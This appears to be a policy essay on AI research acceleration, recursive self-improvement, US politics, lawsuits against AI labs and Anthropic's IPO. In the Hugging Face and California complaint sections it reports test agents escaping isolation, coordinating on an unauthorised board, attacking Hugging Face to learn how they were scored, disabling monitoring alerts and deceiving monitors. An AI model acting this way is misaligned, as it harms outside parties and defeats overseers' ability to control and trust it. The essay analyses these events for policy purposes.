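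The public statement was technically accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell the two apart. Progress that took a year at the old pace would take only about three days longer at 1.97 times that pace than at twice that pace. A reader told "less than two" could easily have imagined 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

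This mattered because a doubling is one of the triggers in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR (2026) had raised a related problem in the spring, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it.

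Zinner explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving at twice the pace they would without significant help from AI. For the second, the company also compares the pace with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

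Anthropic's test is somewhat stricter than METR's because it uses the fastest earlier progress as its baseline. METR compared the past year with an average over nineteen months, and Brinsa reports that a slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later rise look larger. A company could therefore be progressing at twice METR's baseline without having doubled its own best earlier pace. Cotra still thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

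On 2 November, in the paperwork for its stock offering, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had failed to identify a past significant acceleration until afterwards. On 10 November it amended the paperwork to say that it had now met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is going.

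Acting on expectations is reasonable because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waited for an unmistakable trend would respond after the faster research had taken place. But outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

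Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems inside the company, which it calls "eyes on everything". The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and further risk reports with outside review. It has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic had therefore announced that it had reached a danger point it had defined for itself, while its strongest proposed precautions still depended on other companies, a problem that common limits are an attempt to solve.

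### From faster research to recursive self-improvement

Kahn reports that METR's doubling frightened many people in the field, and that many experts now think recursive self-improvement, which he defines as the moment when models can build their successors autonomously, is close. METR did not find this at Anthropic. It wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the parts of training that matter most, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR was mostly measuring people who worked faster with AI's help.

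In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report is strong evidence that AI may soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress may then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. That acceleration depends on a feedback loop. More capable models have to supply more research labour, the labour has to produce more useful research despite limited computing power, and the research has to produce still more capable models. If any of these steps weakens enough, AI can do all the research without progress continuing to accelerate.

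Davidson finds the first step much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. The second step is less certain. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which is evidence against some economists' prediction that such a shortage would prevent any large speed-up. A shortage could still come later, when AI proposes experiments far faster than the company can run them. Davidson also thinks some new methods may work only in larger models, in which case further software improvements would eventually require more chips. He made a smaller upward revision to the last step, since some recent progress seemed to come from research having become easier.

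Cotra's argument about the easiest ideas also applies to this last step. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, AI has to add more and more labour just to keep the pace at double. The pace rises further only if each generation of models adds labour faster than the remaining problems get harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how METR dealt with these objections.

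Time could also slow the loop. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, an earlier analysis from the research group Forethought, identifies the two main obstacles as the fixed amount of computing power available for experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. It argues that both could plausibly be overcome, since better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Another Forethought paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero.

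In the earlier example, the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes a third less time than the one before. If the intervals could keep shrinking forever, they would add up to only 36 months, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into three years. But if training and testing a model always takes at least three months, the intervals are twelve months, eight, a little over five, about three and a half, and three from then on. The company would settle at four generations a year. That would leave very little time to study one generation before the next arrived, even though it isn't a mathematical explosion.

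On 20 November METR published further evidence, this time about publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. They found that the skills useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. For example, if the time horizon for programming were one working day and doubled every four months, it would reach eight working days after a year.

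An AI that can work through more than a week of programming would greatly help researchers, so this growth would strengthen the first step in Davidson's loop. But a steady doubling time isn't itself a sign that AI is speeding up its own progress, because ordinary exponential growth has one too. A long horizon on checkable software tasks also doesn't show that a model can choose a good research direction, because that choice has no answer to check and its result may not be clear for months.

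The most alarming forecasts assume that none of these obstacles matters much. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolate from a short, noisy data series and could easily be wrong by years. But some recent forecasts have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

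The case for slowing down doesn't depend on the forecasts being right. At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress during a six-month safety investigation as it used to make in a year, even if the pace never rises again.

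## 3 to 16 November: elections and lawsuits

In October 2026, AI companies could still decide for themselves whether to slow down. In the first half of November, voters gave control of Congress to a party that wanted binding AI rules, while four nonprofits and the state of California separately asked judges to restrain the companies. Any of these efforts could eventually produce a limit that a company cannot rewrite, but that would take months at least, and none had done so by 22 November, when Pachocki published his essay.

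### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on Tuesday 3 November. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might end up with 56 of the 100 senators and as many as 261 of the 435 representatives.

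It is unclear how much AI had to do with this. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because someone may care a great deal about AI and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. The poll result also combines AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills and water supplies. It is good evidence that voters wanted something done about AI, but weak evidence that they wanted a limit on what models can do.

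Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres, which could slow AI development sooner than any safety law. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. But a shortage of computing power would also hold back safety research, and the shortage would not end when monitoring improved.

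Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) covered Pachocki's proposal and the elections together. According to 凤凰网's *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Democratic wins in the House, the Senate and governors' races could bring closer scrutiny of technology companies and a new push for AI safety rules. Some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee to oversee AI policy. President Trump had opposed broad limits on AI development, so a conflict between the White House and the new Congress seemed possible. Pachocki's essay appeared soon after the elections, which 凤凰网 found intriguing, but the timing does not show that the elections prompted it.

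On 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI to work alongside the existing committees, and asked for a plan from the new leader's first day to support outside evaluation of models. He also wanted the Senate to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement". This went further than anything in the White House Accord, and a ban would have seriously affected OpenAI, since Pachocki had said in September that the company was aiming its research at recursive self-improvement.

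A ban of this kind would be difficult to write. Hickenlooper is concerned about AI systems that advance "autonomously" beyond human control, but people still directed the research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Banning only fully autonomous research would not affect the companies' current work, while banning AI from helping with AI research would outlaw ordinary programming there. Congress would have to set a limit between these two and find a way to measure how much of the research AI was doing.

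Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper with his own plan on 23 November, the day after Pachocki's essay. He proposed a bipartisan joint committee, mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, and liability for developers whose products cause harm, as Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, had sought bipartisan AI legislation but did much of the work in closed meetings, which Hickok and Rotenberg consider a serious mistake.

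Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with the totals Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them.

Some Republicans want AI rules. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Senator Josh Hawley suggested at a hearing on 30 September that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. But senators at the same hearing disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI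 Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A law on liability or outside testing therefore looks much more likely to win enough Republican votes than a limit on AI capability. Trump might sign a modest law of this kind, since he has expressed openness to more guardrails.

Democrats can investigate without the president's signature. They gain the power to subpoena companies when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are keeping a list of the technology and AI investigations that lawmakers have promised in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The subpoena power makes it considerably more realistic to propose that Congress obtain the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's published report. A subpoena would not slow anyone's research, but lawmakers could learn from the evidence whether the case for slowing it is as strong as METR believes.

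### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased experimental models. The agents running on these models were supposed to work in isolation. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had made the incident public on 21 July and called it unprecedented.

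METR concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the evaluation was scored more than to steal the answers. They attacked an outside company to do well on a test. Nobody had told them to, and METR's account does not suggest that they were trying to harm the company. This is worrying because developers train models by rewarding high scores, so models could try to find out how they are scored in almost any test.

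A small security flaw is also much more dangerous when several hundred agents share what they have learned, because they can keep trying different approaches and build on each other's successes. If only one agent finds a way out of a closed environment, engineers can repair the flaw. A company that monitors each agent separately may also miss what the agents are doing together.

California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify at the September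 hearing.

On 29 September, before the state went to court, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wanted no damages, only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", though it acknowledged that the break-in at Hugging Face was serious. The order would be easy for a judge to write because it forbids conduct that most people already assume is illegal. But OpenAI did not choose to break in, and ordering the company not to let it happen again would not tell it how to prevent it.

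### California's complaint against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company, in San Francisco Superior Court on Monday 16 November. He alleges that they misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users. Those cases concern conversations with ChatGPT, whereas California's concerns what happened inside OpenAI's research environment.

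Bonta tells the story of the break-in quite differently from people who describe it as AI going rogue. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". His argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves.
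2. It also knew that they behave unpredictably and can act destructively or deceptively to complete a task.
3. It nevertheless left out or removed the safeguards of its public models when it trained and experimented with new ones.
4. It ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources.
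5. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later.

The third step is weaker than it sounds, because a tester who wants to know the worst that a model can do has to remove the safeguards that make it refuse. Otherwise the test measures the safeguards. But removing them makes containment and monitoring much more important, so the last two steps matter most to the case. If Bonta can prove that there were weeks of warning signs, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected the attack. He has so far only alleged this, and a court has yet to hear OpenAI's evidence.

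Bonta relies on two areas of California law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and he can use it against the unsafe testing and OpenAI's statements about it. Public nuisance law covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people, and lets public officials ask a court to order the source of the harm removed. Local governments in California used it against companies responsible for lead paint, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million towards making homes safe.

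To win an order against a nuisance, Bonta will probably need to show that the danger continues. The attack on Hugging Face ended in July, unlike lead paint, which stays on a wall until someone deals with it, and this may be why he cites later events. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said much the same in September about chain-of-thought monitoring, so he and the state agree about much of the problem.

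According to the complaint, OpenAI deceived the public before the break-in by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta says the company actually developed models that cheat on tasks, try to deceive monitors and carry out cyberattacks. He also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. That accusation is a little awkward because some of his best evidence comes from reports that OpenAI published voluntarily, but honest reports in October do not make the earlier assurances true. The greater problem is that other companies may conclude that they are likely to be sued if they publish their own monitoring failures.

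Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. A thousand violations would cost OpenAI at most $2.5 million, a small sum for the company. If the court counted a misleading assurance as a separate violation for each of a million Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

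The court-ordered changes could matter more than the money. A judge could require stronger isolation for tests, better monitoring or outside inspection, much as the White House Accord does, but with penalties for disobedience. Bonta argued in the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". His argument does not require a limit on how capable models may become, so OpenAI could satisfy it while training ever more powerful models, provided it contained them properly.

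OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on "practical safety standards for the entire industry". Bonta still wrote in his newsletter of 22 November, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety". The newsletter came out on the same day as Pachocki's essay, probably by coincidence, since it is weekly.

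The complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defence, since a company that endangers the public is not excused because its rivals might do so too, and OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. The complaint is stronger as a point about policy. An order that slowed only OpenAI would leave it pausing alone, like company A in the earlier example. The order could still make OpenAI's own tests safer, but it would do little to slow the industry. OpenAI therefore had a practical reason to prefer rules that applied to everyone, whether or not it would have wanted them anyway.

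### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

On 12 November, four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. They asked it to restrain the whole industry. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) described the case as an attempt to stop the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the suit for the plaintiffs.

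The plaintiffs want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). This second request is close to the ban on recursive self-improvement that Hickenlooper suggested a week later, but the plaintiffs think existing law already forbids the practice.

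The plaintiffs base their case on the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta also uses for part of his. Their complaint names five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the executives' own warnings that the technology could cause a catastrophe. They argue that no other industry may treat the development of unsafe products as inevitable, let alone products that "could kill us all" (quoted in Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

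The executives' warnings are good publicity for the case but less useful as proof. If Amodei says that AI could do enormous damage, that shows Anthropic knows of the danger, but not that building the next model breaks a law. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, and the law requires them to build cars with reasonable care but does not close their factories. The plaintiffs would answer that no comparable safety measure exists for superintelligence. That may be true, but a judge would then have to decide that a risk is unacceptable when Congress has not yet done so.

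Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI systems get around safety controls credible, but considers the claims about threats to human existence speculative. He thinks the case strengthens the argument for mandatory audits whatever the outcome. This assessment seems about right, and it suggests a problem with the proposed remedy, a total freeze. The incidents in the complaint support better containment, monitoring and testing, which a company could provide while continuing to build. Justifying a freeze also requires the more speculative claims.

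The nonprofits must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted that a group can qualify by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. An advocacy group that already works on AI safety may well meet that test. Bonta does not have to meet it, because the law allows the attorney general to sue on behalf of the public. He can also seek civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot.

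California has a better chance of winning something than the nonprofits do. Bonta can point to one company, a known victim and an undisputed attack, and he wants the company to change its behavior and pay. The nonprofits are asking a court to prevent harm that mostly hasn't happened yet by stopping the core business of five companies. By 13 November, no court had ruled on their claims and no defendant had responded. A complete freeze looks very unlikely, but if the case survives the companies' first motions to dismiss, it could still lead to a narrower order or reveal internal documents.

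If the nonprofits won, though, the effect on the race would be much greater, because an order binding all five companies at once would impose the joint pause that A and B could not arrange. Companies in China and elsewhere could continue. The suit also puts executives who have called for a slowdown in an odd position, because their lawyers will presumably oppose a compulsory one. This need not be hypocritical, since someone can want a limit that ends when monitoring reaches an agreed standard and still object to an order that a judge might keep in place for years.

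A judge who wanted to grant the freeze would also have to say what it covered. A company can't obey an order against "more capable" systems unless it knows how the court will measure capability and which existing model it will compare new ones with. A new model may be better than its predecessor at programming but worse at medicine, or it may have the same underlying knowledge but more time to reason. In mid-November the companies had no common measure of capability to offer the court, even if they had wanted to help.

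## 19 November: Anthropic's stock market debut

On Thursday 19 November, three days after California sued OpenAI, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Its initial public offering was the largest on record. Two months earlier Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, and he now had many new investors who expected growth. How much that matters for pacing depends largely on whether those investors can force his decisions.

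### The offering and the share price

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. That came to $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks handling the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported a total of about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. It also sold $26 billion of non-voting stock, at the same price, to seven business partners. Most make chips, including Nvidia, whose chief executive had argued in September against a general slowdown.

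The shares opened at $111.50, slipped to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, up 17 per cent on the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed above the offer price even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. The difference probably comes from which shares were counted. At $97.17 a share, the higher value implies about 18 billion shares and the lower one about 13.4 billion. The higher count may include options and notes that holders can still turn into stock.

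The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats wrote in *Fortune* in December. By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to another *Fortune* article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*.

Pachocki published his call for limits on a Sunday, so it could not have affected trading before Monday 23 November. Kahn covered the offering and the call in the same column the next day and treated them as separate stories. The dates alone would be weak evidence of a link. The shares fell 13 per cent between the first trade and the first close, before Pachocki published his call, and later recovered although he had not withdrawn it.

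### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and only one was for sale to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus in which the company describes itself to investors, sets out the classes:

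| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |

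The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, chosen for their knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The founders control almost everything else that shareholders vote on, including the remaining board seats, and would win by 50.1 per cent to 49.9 even if every other shareholder voted against them. This control was meant partly to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

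Lichtenberg reports that the founders lose this vote once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Selling or giving away ordinary shares does not affect the vote, so they can keep their pledges to donate 80 per cent of their equity and stay in charge. The trust's power has no end date, but amendments can change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders leave. He considers the trust good for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

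The right to appoint most of a board also does not guarantee control of it. Before the offering, the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, breaking any tie. He could therefore have won a vote against all of the trust's directors.

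### How far shareholders could object to a slowdown

If Amodei decided to stop training more capable models for a year, shareholders could complain or sell, but they could not vote him out while the founders' share exists. A lawsuit would also be hard to win. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law lets investors with at least $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind sue over a failure to balance these interests. But it protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no sensible person could have approved it. That protection would very likely cover a pause to develop better monitoring.

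The same arrangements make it hard for shareholders to demand more caution. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders can sue to enforce the terms of the trust only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the first day's closing price, that stake would probably be worth around $100 billion. Investors who bought Anthropic stock because of its safety promises mostly have to trust the founders to keep them.

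Shareholders still have some influence through the share price. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, June 2026) suggested that the public-benefit duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay employees in shares. Employees matter because the founders cannot overrule the trust without them. Employees with a lot of stock have a financial reason to dislike a pause, although employees of AI companies also signed the July letter in favour of pacing.

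The company's lenders and suppliers may be a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than its shareholders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a slowdown made Anthropic miss those targets, it could lose funding regardless of what its founders wanted. The Broadcom notes pay for chips, and their interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion, the first year's interest would be nearly $3.8 billion, and interest would keep accumulating even if the company paused training.

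### What Anthropic told investors about safety and pauses

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also tells investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of their successors. Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Pachocki had given a similar warning in September.

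Anthropic says much less about stopping. Sharma describes a process in which the company decides case by case whether to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use. Delaying a release does not pause development, however. A company can withhold a model from customers while using it internally to build the next one, and recursive self-improvement depends on that internal use.

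Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, covers development as well as release. Sharma explains that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if the company relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the danger other developers create anyway. This rule is sensible because a company in a race can use that argument to justify almost anything, but Amodei and the officer still make the ordinary decisions on their own.

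Mowshowitz interpreted the filing to mean that everything in Amodei's plan beyond embedded evaluators has to apply across the industry. He added that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Nine days before the debut, the company had told investors that its research had met its own threshold for dangerous acceleration.

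Anthropic had already taken this position on pacing in June. Days after it filed confidentially to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported. Anthropic cannot plausibly refuse to pause alone on the grounds that its shareholders would forbid it, because Amodei and his co-founders set up the company's control structure so that shareholders don't have that power.

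### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an even larger operating loss. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Mowshowitz. That is an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. He considered the quarter disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thought the company had struggled relative to OpenAI.

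OpenAI had also filed a draft prospectus by June. At the time, Axios expected OpenAI to publish it before Anthropic priced its shares, but by late October observers expected OpenAI to list in 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). When it does, investors will compare it with Anthropic, which earns more and is already profitable by its own measure.

This gives OpenAI conflicting interests in a common limit. It loses money, and training its next model is expensive. If its rivals also had to wait, it could save some of that money without falling further behind. But OpenAI also has to persuade new investors to cover its losses until it becomes profitable. That is harder if its best models might have to stop improving for an unknown period while it still has to pay for data centres under contract. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so OpenAI's finances are poor evidence for or against Pachocki's sincerity.

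### Whether a listing makes pacing harder or easier

Sharma argues that commercial pressure, which a listing increases, makes it harder to slow down. He imagines a company that has promised customers a launch and reserved the computing power for it when the safety team asks for more time. In his view, support for responsible AI gives way when someone has to approve missing a revenue target. He wants boards to decide in advance who can order a pause, what must change before work resumes and what happens to a manager who ignores the order. He also suggests calculating the cost of a 90-day delay before each launch, to check whether a pause would put the company in financial crisis.

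This test can be roughly applied to Anthropic. If a delay kept revenue flat when it would otherwise have grown by another 45 per cent, the company would lose about $7.6 billion in revenue in a quarter. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and the two share sales added nearly $118 billion before fees, so it could easily afford the delay. In this respect the listing made a short pause easier, because Anthropic now has much more money to fund itself during one.

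A long pause, by contrast, could leave Anthropic unable to pay for the computing power it has agreed to buy. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are presumably spread over many years, but the company can make them only if it keeps growing quickly. Anthropic made the commitments while it was still private, so they would be a reason to avoid a long pause even if it had never gone public.

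Anthropic's history offers some support for Sharma's worry. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack article, says that the company loosened its safety policy in steps and that "every step happened at a higher valuation". Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment entirely in February 2026, the same month Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation.

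The pattern is real, but it is weak evidence that investors caused the change, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost anything the company did would have coincided with a higher one. The company also removed the commitment nine months before it listed, so stock market investors can't have been the cause, though private ones may have been. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, offers a more sympathetic explanation. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, although it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. The constraint in that case is mainly competition, which companies could ease through an agreement with each other, but not through a change of shareholders.

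The State of AI, a small news outlet, emphasises disclosure and liability instead. It argues that for years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little downside, and could even benefit commercially because the warnings set it apart from other companies. A warning in a prospectus is different because it is addressed to people deciding whether to buy the stock, and investors who lose money can sue if the company misled them.

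That liability could make a shared limit easier to keep. In the earlier example of companies A and B, suppose each values the safety gained from a joint pause at 20 instead of 40. Keeping the agreement is then worth 70 to A, and secretly breaking it is worth 80. But if A has told its investors that it is observing the limit, breaking it also risks lawsuits and penalties for a false statement. If the expected losses from these exceed 10, A does better by keeping the agreement. Google, Meta and SpaceX are already listed, so once OpenAI joins them, all five companies that the nonprofits sued in November will have similar duties to investors. American securities law would still mostly not apply to developers in China.

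However, this protection is limited, because securities law punishes misleading statements but does not forbid dangerous research. A company that warns in advance that it may abandon a limit can usually do so without having misled anyone, and 94 pages of risks leave plenty of room for such warnings. The rules also exist to benefit investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public.

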